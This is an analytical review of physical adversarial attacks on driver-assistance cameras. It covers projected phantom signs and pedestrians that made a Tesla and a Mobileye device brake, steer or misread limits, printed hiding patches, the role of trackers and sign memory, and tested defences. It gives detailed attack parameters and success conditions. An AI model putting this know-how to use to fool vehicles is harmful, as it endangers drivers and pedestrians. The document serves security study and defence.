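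The Model X had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but the radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid object where the picture was projected. Nassi and colleagues think the car probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and acted on the camera's detection alone, though they couldn't inspect the software. It may also be that the camera alone could trigger gentle braking, while an emergency stop required a detection by another sensor. The small drop in speed fits either explanation. In both cases, the other sensors didn't prevent the car from reacting to the picture.

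The picture projected onto the road needed more preparation than a sign projected onto a wall. Ben Nassi told Threatpost, in *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, that the team had to adapt the picture to the car's viewpoint and brighten it because the road reflected light poorly. A picture adapted to one viewpoint looks distorted from others, so a phantom on the road may work over a smaller range of positions than one on a wall.

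In one test, researchers projected lane lines that curved towards the other side of the road, and a Tesla followed them. The driver then braked and took control, according to Ars Technica's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot* (2020). The test shows that false lines could start a dangerous manoeuvre in a production car, but not whether the car would have corrected itself if the driver had not intervened.

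According to the same article, an assistant held the projector in the Tesla tests because of local drone laws. The drone demonstration tested only the Mobileye device, so these tests do not show that a projector on a drone can make a Tesla brake or steer.

To measure how long a sign must be visible for the Tesla to recognise it, the researchers prepared 24 videos of a stop sign that flashed on and off. The sign appeared 24 times for one frame (about 41 milliseconds) each in the first video, 23 times for two frames each in the second, and so on, up to a single appearance lasting a full second. The Tesla recognised every sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames.

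The system recognised all 105 appearances in the videos that were longer than ten frames. If these were independent trials, that would imply a true recognition rate of at least 97%, at 95% confidence. But they all involved the same screen at the same distance, so the result is good evidence only for a clear picture two metres from a stationary car. The tests also measured only recognition, and a car can recognise a sign without braking for it.

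In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) showed a stop sign for half a second in the upper left corner of a video advertisement. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to avoid hacking a real billboard. A Tesla with Autopilot engaged identified the sign and stopped in the road.

This is the most dramatic response in the table. The car went on to stop even though the phantom sign had disappeared after half a second, so an attacker may need to show a sign only briefly to cause a complete manoeuvre.

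The result may not hold for a projected stop sign, because a television produces its own light and doesn't depend on the colour or texture of a wall. The researchers told Wired that the attack could easily be adapted to a highway billboard, but they didn't test this in their demonstration, and most billboards are much further from the car's path than a television in the middle of the road.

### Four display times

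Accounts of these experiments mention display times between 100 and 500 milliseconds, and sometimes attach a figure to the wrong test. The figures belong to the following tests:

- **100 milliseconds** was the shortest display that fooled the Mobileye device in the projected speed-limit tests.
- **125 milliseconds** most likely comes from the later Mobileye tests with digital billboards. Wired reported that an eighth of a second fooled that device.
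- **416 milliseconds**, often rounded to 0.42 seconds, was the time above which the Tesla recognised every stop sign on the white screen.
- **500 milliseconds** was how long the stop sign appeared in the advertisement that stopped the Tesla.

The confusion comes partly from the researchers, whose project page says that a 125-millisecond stop sign stopped the Tesla, while their papers on the billboard test give 500 milliseconds. The 500-millisecond figure may also be slightly off, because *Demo* says that the sign filled nine consecutive frames, which would last 375 milliseconds at the common rate of 24 frames per second.

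The shortest appearance that fooled the Mobileye device lasted 100 milliseconds, while the Tesla never failed to recognise appearances longer than 416 milliseconds. The Tesla may well have recognised some shorter ones, so these times don't prove that the Mobileye device is easier to fool.

### The makers' responses

The researchers emailed their findings to Mobileye and Tesla between May and October 2019. They relayed both companies' replies to Threatpost, which published them.

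Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest". In its view, the device had detected an image of a street sign and had correctly accepted it.

Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had altered the car's configuration by switching on an experimental stop-sign feature that Tesla did not yet consider part of the product. The researchers answered that this feature did not affect the braking for the pedestrian or the steering along false lanes. They left the stop-sign demonstration out of their first paper.

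Tesla's objection is fair for that stop-sign demonstration, because customers didn't have the feature. It doesn't explain the car's reaction to the pedestrian or the lane lines. The later billboard test is harder to judge because *Demo* doesn't specify which stop-sign feature the car was using.

In October 2020, before the researchers presented their billboard work, Tesla told them that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers who keep their hands on the wheel and are ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people don't use it that way. Ars Technica cited a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on.

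The lane test gives Tesla's answer some support because the driver took over in time. But that driver knew about the experiment and was watching for an error. An ordinary driver would have less warning, and sudden braking leaves less time to intervene than a gradual drift.

Neither company denied that its system had responded to the pictures. The disagreement is over whether the system should be expected to distinguish pictures from real objects. Nassi and colleagues agree with Mobileye that phantoms are not bugs, because no programming mistake causes them and no simple patch would remove them. They argue that the fault lies in the training data, which shows real objects but no projections labelled as fake. A detector therefore learns the outline and colours of a pedestrian, but not that a pedestrian must be solid.

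This explanation accounts for why simple pictures fooled products from two companies, neither of which had revealed its network. It also fits an accidental case described in *bAdvertisement*, in which a Tesla identified a Burger King sign as a stop sign and slowed to a stop. But training explains only why the camera reported an object. Whether the car then brakes also depends on how its software weighs camera data against data from other sensors.

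A driver can ignore a displayed limit of 90 km/h on a narrow city street, so Mobileye's answer is more convincing for a device that only displays a number than for a car that brakes or changes speed in response to the same reading. The researchers later built a detector designed to distinguish phantoms from real objects using only the camera.

Charlie Miller, then head of autonomous vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that these attacks would not work on most truly autonomous cars. Those cars have lidar, which isn't affected when the picture on a billboard changes.

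Lidar can help a car reject a phantom pedestrian, because the projected image is flat. It helps less with a phantom sign, because real signs are also flat and lidar can't read a speed limit. The car would need another reason to reject the sign, such as the sign's position or a map of known signs.

Ben Nassi warned that a car that ignores every obstacle detected by only one sensor will sometimes ignore a real one, and he expects this to cause accidents. Miller replied that this problem had already been solved in cars with lidar. The Ben-Gurion group didn't test a car with lidar, so its results don't show whether he is right.

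### Strengths and gaps in the evidence

These tests provide the strongest evidence that projected images can affect cars on the road. The researchers knew nothing about the products' networks and projected ordinary pictures, which the products' software turned into false speed limits, braking and steering. In most other projector experiments, researchers chose a public network, learned its weaknesses and counted its errors. Ordinary pictures should also work on other products better than adversarial patterns would, because any system that reads stop signs should recognise a clear picture of one unless it has some way to reject pictures.

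The evidence on how often an attack would succeed is much weaker. The group tested one Mobileye model and one Tesla model. Only two tests, the hourly Mobileye drives and the flashing stop signs, repeated trials under fixed conditions, and both used a white screen. Roads rarely have such a clean, bright surface directly ahead of the car.

The researchers describe only one successful demonstration each for the drone, the pedestrian and the advertisement. These show that the attacks are possible, but without the number of failed attempts, readers can't tell how often they work.

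The researchers also chose favourable places and times. For safety, they had to use closed roads and a campus, where no other traffic blocked the view or lit the scene. Wired reported that the first projection tests took place at night, when the pictures were visible. None of the group's descriptions of these tests includes a lux measurement, so it is hard to predict the result on a lit street.

People also disagree about whether the Tesla's behaviour was a failure. Ars Technica wrote that the car responded "pretty reasonably" to deliberate attempts to confuse it. Slowing slightly for a shape that looks like a person is sensible when the detection is uncertain. Stopping completely for an image shown for half a second in an advertisement is much harder to defend, because it could cause a rear-end collision on a busy road.

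### Newer cars

Even the newest product tested, Tesla's hardware 3, entered production in 2019, and Tesla began installing its successor in 2023. A limited search of papers and news from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the projector tests on newer Tesla or Mobileye systems or on robotaxis.

Two later studies examine related weaknesses, but neither repeats the phantom tests. *PaniCar* (2025) covers how emergency-vehicle lights affect driver-assistance systems, and Wang, Xie and colleagues tried printed attacks on newer commercial sign readers.

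The closest recent work tests components instead of complete cars. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses. Simple repeating patterns made one commercial camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

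This result matters for phantoms because stereo vision is one way to detect that a projected pedestrian is flat, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues show that an attacker can corrupt its distance estimates. But they changed the apparent distance of real obstacles and didn't test a car that people can buy, so the study doesn't show whether a current car would treat a projected pedestrian as real.

Newer systems could be harder or easier to fool. They may combine several cameras and many frames to work out the shape of the scene, which should help them recognise a flat picture on the road. But Tesla began to remove radar from new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, so many of its cars rely more heavily on cameras than the Model X in these tests did. The 2023 patent application also says that systems with several cameras are typically more sensitive and can detect phantoms at lower light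 levels. It gives no figures, and the claim may rest on little more than a comparison of the Tesla with the single-camera Mobileye device.

Even the original cars may no longer respond the same way, because Tesla updates their software. According to the researchers, the experimental stop-sign code was already gone from the car's firmware when Threatpost reported on the first tests in 2020.

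## From a misread frame to a wrong manoeuvre

An error in one camera frame changes how a car drives only if the later stages of the software don't filter it out. The Tesla and Mobileye tests included those stages but couldn't show how each one handled a phantom.

Two studies led by Ningfei Wang of the University of California, Irvine, examine the later stages more directly. In one, researchers connected measured detection rates to a complete driving system in a simulator. In the other, they drove production cars past altered signs. Both studies used printed patterns, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to projected light.

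### Tracking and confirmation

Some driving software uses far lower tracker settings than the common recommendation of *H* = 6 detections to open a track and *R* = 60 misses to delete it. Wang, Luo and colleagues give *H* = 4 and *R* = 6 for Baidu Apollo and *H* = 3 and *R* = 5 for Autoware.AI, both open-source driving systems.

This difference greatly affects a hiding attack's chance of success. If a pattern hides a tracked object in 90% of frames and its failures fall at random, it has a 53% chance of hiding the object for six frames in a row, but only a 0.2% chance for sixty.

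Jia and colleagues calculated that, with *R* at 60, a hiding attack must succeed in more than 98.3% of frames, or 59 in 60. Even that rate gives only a 36% chance of hiding the object in every frame of a given 60-frame run.

They also found a way around the problem by shifting the detector's box instead of erasing it, so that the tracker infers a false movement and predicts the object's position wrongly. This attack needed only two or three frames on average, whatever the values of *H* and *R*. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, reports that another team later misled a different kind of tracker with projected patterns. Such attacks need precise control over where the false box appears, which is difficult when the car and its target are moving.

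A wrong label can also make a tracker discard an object's track. Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in software, using recorded street data. After half a second, the tracker had discarded the car's track and its history of movement. A projected pattern that only changes an object's class may therefore do more damage than its effect on single frames suggests, although this test did not use a projector.

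The confirmation rule works against appearing attacks that flicker. If a false object shows up in 20% of frames at random, the chance that it appears in any given four consecutive frames is 0.16%. The rule is much less effective against a steady picture of a pedestrian, because a detector that accepts it in one frame will probably accept it in the next.

### Simulated drives past printed stop signs

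Wang, Luo and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with adversarial patterns from three published attacks. They filmed the signs on sunny days at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found each sign in nine stretches of the approach.

In the simulator, the program dropped stop-sign detections at the measured rates. A tracker, a planner from Apollo and a standard controller then drove the car towards the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h). The simulator ran each attack ten times at each speed.

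The car never crossed the stop line, even with a pattern that succeeded in 71.2% of frames. The tracker had always registered the sign by the time the car reached its minimum braking distance, which was about 15 metres at 48 km/h. With one of the patterns, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The 71.2% figure overstates the pattern's effect. It is an unweighted average over the nine stretches, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector, YOLOv2, never found the unaltered sign either. The same average for the unaltered sign is about 66%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points. The case is therefore less convincing than it first appears as evidence that the later software protected the car from a powerful attack.

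The simulation may also have overstated how hard it is to hide an object. It dropped each detection at random, whereas real misses tend to cluster. A tracker deletes an object only after a long run of misses, and clustering makes such runs more likely.

The researchers then recomputed the patterns to work best at the distances that determine whether the car can stop, from the minimum braking distance out to the farthest point at which the detector can find the sign. The table compares the original patterns with the new ones.

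| Detector | Success over all distances | Success over the critical distances | Runs in which the new pattern made the car cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% at 40 km/h |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% at 40 km/h, 100% at 48 km/h |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% at 40 km/h, 80% at 48 km/h, 100% at 56 km/h |

The original patterns caused no violations at any of these speeds. The new YOLOv5 pattern caused a violation in every run at 56 km/h, although it fooled its detector in 62.3% of frames overall, a lower rate than the original YOLOv2 pattern achieved. Where the misses occur therefore matters more than their average number.

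The new patterns worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking farther from the sign. The detectors were hardest to fool at close range, but by then a fast car is too close to stop in time.

The original attacks' failure also depended on hard braking. In a further test at 56 km/h, the original YOLOv5 pattern never caused a violation when the car braked at 6.0 m/s². When the car braked more gently, at 3.4 m/s², the pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Gentle braking has to begin about 36 metres from the sign, where the pattern was highly effective.

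The results were worse for pedestrians than for signs. The team took a published T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from a detector and added it digitally to real videos. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a recomputed one. The simulated system relied on the camera, so no radar or lidar could correct the mistake.

### Printed signs and four production cars

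Wang, Xie and colleagues tested commercial sign readers in a study presented in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose the four from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but don't say which one they left out.

One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, so there were five sign-reading functions to attack. The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and computed each against two public networks. They made three drives for each of the 30 combinations of attack, network and function.

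They drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons with 25,000 to 30,000 lux of ambient light. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs on every drive.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
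| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, and both worked on all three drives. The attack with the best published record failed in every combination tested, even though its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial car.

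This is the best available evidence that success against public networks is a poor guide to success against products. It doesn't establish a precise rate for any one car, because three failures in three drives are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The study's estimate that its results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023 is too high, because it counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested just one model from each of four.

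**Sign memory.** The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs, so they parked each car in view of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, and drove past its former position 20 to 60 seconds later. Three of the four models still stored the sign in every trial. They displayed a speed limit as they passed the empty spot, or kept displaying a stop sign until they reached it.

The researchers call this *spatial memorization* because the system drops an object from memory based on the car's position, not elapsed time. An ordinary tracker keeps an object for about three seconds at most.

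Memory can't explain all the results. The fourth model kept the stop sign in memory for no more than 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed. The car on which two attacks succeeded did have a memory. Poor transfer probably accounts for much of the low success rate, with memory as an additional obstacle.

### Repeated looks at the same sign

A car with sign memory gets several chances to read a sign on each approach. Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into periods just long enough for the system to store a sign, called "looks" here. The number of looks is

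*m* = *d* ÷ (*v* × *t*),

where *d* is the distance from which the system can read the sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the time it needs to store one. A hiding attack has to succeed at every look, and an appearing attack at only one. If *h* is the chance of success per look for a hiding attack and *a* the chance for an appearing attack, and the looks are independent,

hiding success = *h*ᵐ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ.

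When the chance of success changes along the approach, the first formula becomes the product of the separate chances of success, and the second becomes one minus the product of the separate chances of failure.

A car travelling at 50 km/h that can read a sign from 28 metres and store it in 0.2 seconds has time for ten looks before it passes the sign. The table gives the results if the ten looks are independent and if they all succeed or fail together.

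| Attack | Success per look | Ten independent looks | Ten looks that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 77% | 7% | 77% |
| Hiding | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Appearing | 20% | 89% | 20% |

If each look is independent, a hiding attack needs a 93% chance of success per look to have an even chance of working over the whole approach, while an appearing attack needs only 7%.

Real frames are correlated, so these figures illustrate the asymmetry and don't estimate what would happen on a road. The 77% matches the frame-level rate for the two object detectors in Lovisotto and colleagues' stop-sign drive, but one look can span several frames. Hiding a sign is harder per look than per frame if the system stores the sign after detecting it in one frame, but may be easier if the system must detect it in several frames in a row.

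The study's own recalculation supports the same conclusion. It averages over three speeds and, because the true storage time is unknown, over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. When the attacker knew the network, RP2's hiding rate fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% per approach, while SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. The success rate of SIB's appearing attack rose from 29.1% to 87.6%.

A car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 misses the real limit and stores a false one. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the attack has to work close to the sign; otherwise, the first reading, from far away, decides the outcome. They didn't test which rule the cars follow.

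### The distance needed to stop

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *b* stops in a distance of

*v*² ÷ (2*b*).

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking at a fairly comfortable 3 m/s² stops in about 32 metres (13.9² ÷ 6). The table does not include any delay before the brakes respond.

| Speed | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 3 m | 1.4 m |
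| 30 km/h | 12 m | 6 m |
| 50 km/h | 32 m | 16 m |
| 80 km/h | 82 m | 41 m |

The stop-sign drive by Lovisotto and colleagues covered the approach from 18 metres to 7. At 50 km/h, a car must recognise the sign from 32 metres away to brake comfortably, so hiding it only over the last 18 metres may come too late. The car would already have slowed to about 37 km/h at the 18-metre mark. If it stores the signs it has detected, it would keep braking, but otherwise it might stop braking if its tracker then lost the sign.

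At the actual drive's speed of 15 km/h, the recording ends too early. A car at that speed can stop in 3 metres, so it could recognise the sign within the last 7 metres, which the recording didn't cover, and still stop in time.

To make a car run a stop sign at 50 km/h, a projected pattern would have to work from the farthest point where the system can read the sign until the car is about 16 metres away, too close to stop in time even with hard braking. Wang, Xie and colleagues started their drives about 50 metres away to be sure that every car began out of range. No published projector trial covers that whole approach.

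Short range limits a phantom attack much less, because the later a car detects the phantom, the harder it has to brake. A car at 50 km/h that first detects a projected pedestrian 18 metres ahead has to brake at 5.4 m/s² to stop in time, whereas at 60 metres gentle braking would be enough.

### From printed patterns to projected light

Tracking, sign memory and braking distance are properties of the car, so they affect a false image the same way whether it is printed or projected. The asymmetry between hiding and appearing attacks should therefore also apply to projected attacks, as should the warning about averages. A projected hiding attack that works in most frames but fails over a short stretch of the approach would probably fail against a car that stores the signs it detects.

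The success rates from the commercial tests don't carry over to projected patterns. Those tests took place in bright sun, where the projector used by Lovisotto and colleagues would have added only about 3% to the light on the sign. In a dim street, the same projector can recolour the whole face of a sign, which may disturb a detector more than a few printed patches do. Nobody has run the commercial test at dusk with projected patterns, so the success rate of such patterns could be higher or lower than 6.67%.

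Poor transfer probably carries over, at least in part, from printed patterns to projected ones, because researchers compute both in much the same way. Some projected patterns also transferred poorly in the indoor tests.

We can infer little about phantoms from the 28 failed combinations, because phantoms don't depend on a flaw in one network. Three of the four cars stored a real sign after it was in view for one second, so they would presumably store a convincing phantom too. This is also consistent with the Tesla stopping for a sign shown for half a second, although the study doesn't show whether that car had the same kind of memory.

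### Planning and control

Even a lasting error may not produce the manoeuvre an attacker wants. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three complete driving programs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They knew the internals of each program's neural network and placed patterns in the scene to try to make the car stop or steer wrongly.

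The stopping patterns made all three programs stop their cars, but the steering patterns failed at first. They changed the path that the networks proposed but hardly changed the steering commands. Two of the programs compare the proposed path with satellite-navigation points along the route, and follow the route if the path differs too much from it. When the researchers switched off this rule in one program, its car left the lane. In the other, the steering controller still smoothed out the error.

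For one program, this rule alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The small robot car that Nguyen and colleagues steered with false lane lines had no comparable check, and any check in the Tesla that followed projected lines was evidently too weak to stop it. Real satellite navigation is also less exact than a simulator's, so a production car may not be able to rely on it to choose a lane.

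The stopping result applies fairly well to projection. The simulator's lighting washed out the patterns, so Wong and colleagues made them emit their own light. This made the patterns behave more like a bright display than a printed poster, but it also meant the simulation avoided the problem of ambient light.

Some newer systems replace the separate stages with one network that turns sensor data into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on several of these planners using recorded drives. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions, and in the one drive it examined in detail, they never sent the car off the road or the wrong way. Across all the drives, patches reduced one planner's performance by at most 3.3%, but the same planner was highly vulnerable when the researchers altered its camera images directly, so digital attacks on these planners can't replace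 physical tests.

### Radar, lidar and maps

Many cars routinely compare the camera's findings with those of another sensor, even if they have no special defence against fakes. How much this helps depends on the rule for resolving disagreements between the sensors. The table shows the two simplest rules.

| Rule | Projected pedestrian | Real car hidden from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | The car brakes for nothing | The car brakes because the other sensor finds the obstacle |
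| Brake only if both sensors agree | The car ignores the phantom | The car may not brake |

Neither rule handles both attacks. Real systems weigh the sensors in more complicated ways, but the conflict remains, because a system that can act on one sensor alone can also act on that sensor's mistakes. The Tesla that slowed for a projected pedestrian behaved as the first rule would predict.

A projector can't change an object's shape, so a car covered in projected light still reflects laser pulses and radar waves. This makes a vehicle much harder to hide from a system that combines cameras with lidar and radar than from a camera alone. The extra sensors protect signs less, since lidar can't read them.

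Researchers have seldom tested these combinations. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or positioning were tested against a system that combined sensors. Using several sensors doesn't guarantee safety. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined 21 papers that reported failures of a whole vehicle system. The attacks were split fairly evenly between systems with one type of sensor and systems with several. But the review looked for papers about system failures, so it can't show how often systems with several sensors withstand attacks. Most of the attacks took place in simulators.

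A map of known signs could defeat both kinds of sign attack. The car would stop at a mapped junction even if the camera missed the sign, and it could treat a stop sign that isn't on the map as suspect. But the second check could also flag genuine signs put up for roadworks and accidents, because no map has recorded them.

Ordinary cars may not have this protection. Wang, Xie and colleagues confirmed that 13 brands use cameras to read signs, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system uses anything else. Their results didn't depend on maps in any case, because no map would have included the temporary signs they used on a car-park roof.

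### When brief braking is already harmful

A missed stop sign causes a crash only if somebody is crossing and the driver doesn't step in. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that sign attacks do harm only in particular traffic situations. A phantom that triggers braking does harm only if another vehicle is following too closely.

If both drivers brake equally hard, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by roughly

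speed lost by the front car × reaction time of the driver behind.

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the Tesla's drop of 6 km/h would shorten the gap between the two cars by about 2.5 metres. One second of hard braking at 6 m/s² would shorten it by 9 metres, and a complete stop from 50 km/h would shorten it by 21. A driver who follows one second behind at 50 km/h has a gap of only 14 metres.

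The slight slowing is therefore harmless in most traffic, but one second of hard braking is dangerous if the driver behind is tailgating or looking away. A complete stop can cause a collision even at a following distance that many drivers consider normal. The danger begins as soon as the car brakes harder than the driver behind expects, so the phantom doesn't have to last until the car has stopped.

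## Defences tested against projected images

Most defences that researchers have tested against projected light either make a network harder to fool or check whether a detected object is real. There is no public evidence that any car maker uses one of these defences against projectors.

### Adversarial training

In *adversarial training*, a network learns from pictures altered to mislead it. At each step, the program finds the small change to the pixels that would most increase the network's error, makes that change, and trains the network to give the correct label. Lovisotto and colleagues trained new copies of their two sign classifiers this way, then ran the indoor videos of the projected stop sign through both and counted the frames in which each missed the sign.

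| Ambient light | Gtsrb-CNN, original | Gtsrb-CNN, adversarially trained | Lisa-CNN, original | Lisa-CNN, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 99.96% | 20.23% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| 180 lux | 90.53% | 23.57% | 99.95% | 0.88% |
| 300 lux | 56.51% | 48.18% | 99.81% | 0.00% |
| 440 lux | 56.34% | 40.24% | 98.44% | 0.59% |
| 600 lux | 12.79% | 10.91% | 69.05% | 0.04% |

The training slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary signs, from 98.47% to 98.08% for Gtsrb-CNN and from 95.90% to 95.55% for Lisa-CNN. Gtsrb-CNN made about four more errors per thousand signs, an increase of about a quarter.

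The results of adversarial training look excellent for Lisa-CNN but mixed for Gtsrb-CNN, which still missed the sign in nearly half the frames at 300 lux. Glare from the floodlight doesn't explain those misses, because the same network missed the sign in 0.0% of frames at that light level when the patterns were made for the other three networks.

But the test can't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. The researchers made the patterns for the original networks, and any retraining changes a network's weaknesses, so some of the protection may have come from retraining alone.

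Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. A proper test would require computing new patterns against the adversarially trained networks and filming those. Their result is good evidence that an old pattern can stop working after a network is retrained, but weak evidence that adversarial training would stop an attacker who has a copy of the new network.

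### Random resizing

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried *input randomisation*, which randomly changes the size and position of each picture before the classifier receives it. This can defeat a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions, but the program averaged over many sizes and angles when computing the projected patterns, so they didn't depend on exact positions.

At 120 lux, randomisation lowered the miss rate for the Gtsrb-CNN classifier only from 99.96% to 99.55%. At 600 lux, it raised the rate from 12.79% to 51.37%. The researchers' explanation is that the original classifiers had been trained on too little variety to cope with the resizing. Many of the extra misses would therefore probably have occurred without a projector.

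### Searching for a small suspicious region

SentiNet, a method for detecting physical attacks, looks for a small region of an image that controls the network's output. For example, a flower sticker might make a classifier classify a stop sign as a warning sign. SentiNet finds the part of the picture that contributed most to that output, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures. If the flower makes the classifier classify those pictures as warning signs too, SentiNet flags it as an attack, because an ordinary piece of a sign rarely has that effect.

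A projected pattern can cover the whole sign, with each part adding a little to the error. If SentiNet cuts out one part and pastes it onto another picture, that part is too weak to change the picture's label. If SentiNet cuts out the whole sign, the cutout covers most of the other picture, and a genuine sign pasted there could also change the label. In both cases, the test gives much the same result for the projection as for an ordinary image.

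Lovisotto and colleagues ran SentiNet on 100 attacked frames for each network and light level, using two versions of the test. The attack escaped detection in 93% to 100% of frames, averaging 96%. They had not designed the patterns to evade SentiNet, so an attacker who knew about it would have had little need to change them.

SentiNet might work better against projections that cover only a small patch of an object, like those of Biton and colleagues. All three defences tested were designed for classifiers. Lovisotto and colleagues tested no defence for the two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN.

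A related attack suggests repairing the picture as another defence. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) shone a rapidly flickering LED on signs. People saw steady light, but the camera records its picture line by line, so the flicker appeared as coloured stripes. The attack produced a stable wrong reading in up to 94% of frames.

Their software defence detects the stripes and tries to restore the sign's normal appearance. It brought classification accuracy back to 80% in just over half the trials, and to 100% in just over 5%. The defence may not work against projectors, because a projected pattern doesn't have to form regular stripes.

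### A committee of networks for phantoms

A phantom sign is a clear picture of a sign, so training a detector to read signs more reliably won't make it reject the phantom. Nassi and colleagues instead built GhostBusters, a program that checks each sign after an ordinary detector has found it. Four small networks analyse different aspects of the image:

- **Context.** This network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there. The top of a post is plausible, but the middle of the road is not.
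- **Surface.** This network receives a close crop of the sign in colour. Bricks or leaves showing through the picture suggest a projection.
- **Light.** This network receives only the brightness of each point. A projected sign is often brighter than a painted one would be in the same place.
- **Depth.** This network receives a map of how far each point moved between two consecutive frames. As the car advances, a real sign on a post shifts against the background, while a phantom moves with the wall behind it.

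A fifth network combines detailed values from inside the other four, rather than just their yes-or-no outputs, so it can learn which combinations of clues are suspicious.

To train and test the committee, the group filmed real signs on night drives through a city and phantom signs on drives past nine surfaces. The patent application for the system, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms*, adds that the group used 40 types of phantom and that some test surfaces did not appear in the training pictures. The table shows the share of phantoms that different combinations detected with the threshold set to accept every real sign in the test.

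| Networks used | Phantoms detected |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| One ordinary network, for comparison | 90.6% |

Combining clues clearly helps, but adding the light network to the context and surface networks made detection much worse, probably because of the strict threshold. If one real sign looks very much like a phantom, the threshold must move far enough to accept it, which also lets many phantoms pass. The detection rate can therefore depend on a handful of unusual real signs.

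The zero rejection rate is also less certain than it sounds, because the group set the threshold using the test pictures themselves. The committee might reject a real sign in a different city. The test had 5,108 pictures, both real and phantom. Even if all of them had been independent pictures of real signs, zero rejections would be compatible with a true rejection rate of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

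According to one secondary account, the committee caught 97.6% of phantoms and rejected about 2% of real objects. That account describes three networks, which matches the early version that Nassi and colleagues released in January 2020, before they added a fourth network for depth. The reported 99.4% detection rate, with no real objects rejected, is for the later four-network version. In the group's later results, 97.6% is also the score of the single network used for comparison, but that score is 90.6% in the patent application.

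The group attacked the GhostBusters committee with eight standard methods for altering images, giving the attacker full knowledge of its networks. On average, the committee's accuracy was more than 50% higher than that of any single member. This is a stronger test than Lovisotto and colleagues gave their defences, but it doesn't replace a trial with projected light. The methods change image data directly, which gives the attacker more control than a projector would, but they don't test a real attacker's ability to choose the place and the surface.

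The committee checks only objects that the detector has already reported, so it offers no protection when a projected pattern hides a real stop sign. The tests covered only traffic signs at night. They provide no detection rate for a pedestrian projected onto the road, like the one that made a Tesla slow down, or for a sign inside a billboard advertisement.

The group reports that, within those limits, the committee cut the average success rate of phantom signs against seven public sign detectors from about 90% to below 1%. The committee took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, so computing time is unlikely to prevent its use in cars.

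### The cost of rejecting real signs

A 2% rejection rate would be a serious problem in daily use. A car that passes 300 real signs would wrongly reject about six of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of passing all 300 without one would be

0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

After 34 signs, the car would have an even chance of having made at least one error. Rejecting a speed limit sign might leave the old limit on the display, but the car could drive through a junction without stopping if it rejected a stop sign.

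Phantoms are also presumably far rarer than real signs. If one sign in a million were a phantom, a committee that rejected 2% of real signs would reject about 20,000 of them for every phantom it caught. The patent application says that even a small rejection rate could make the system unusable, so it sets the threshold at zero rejections.

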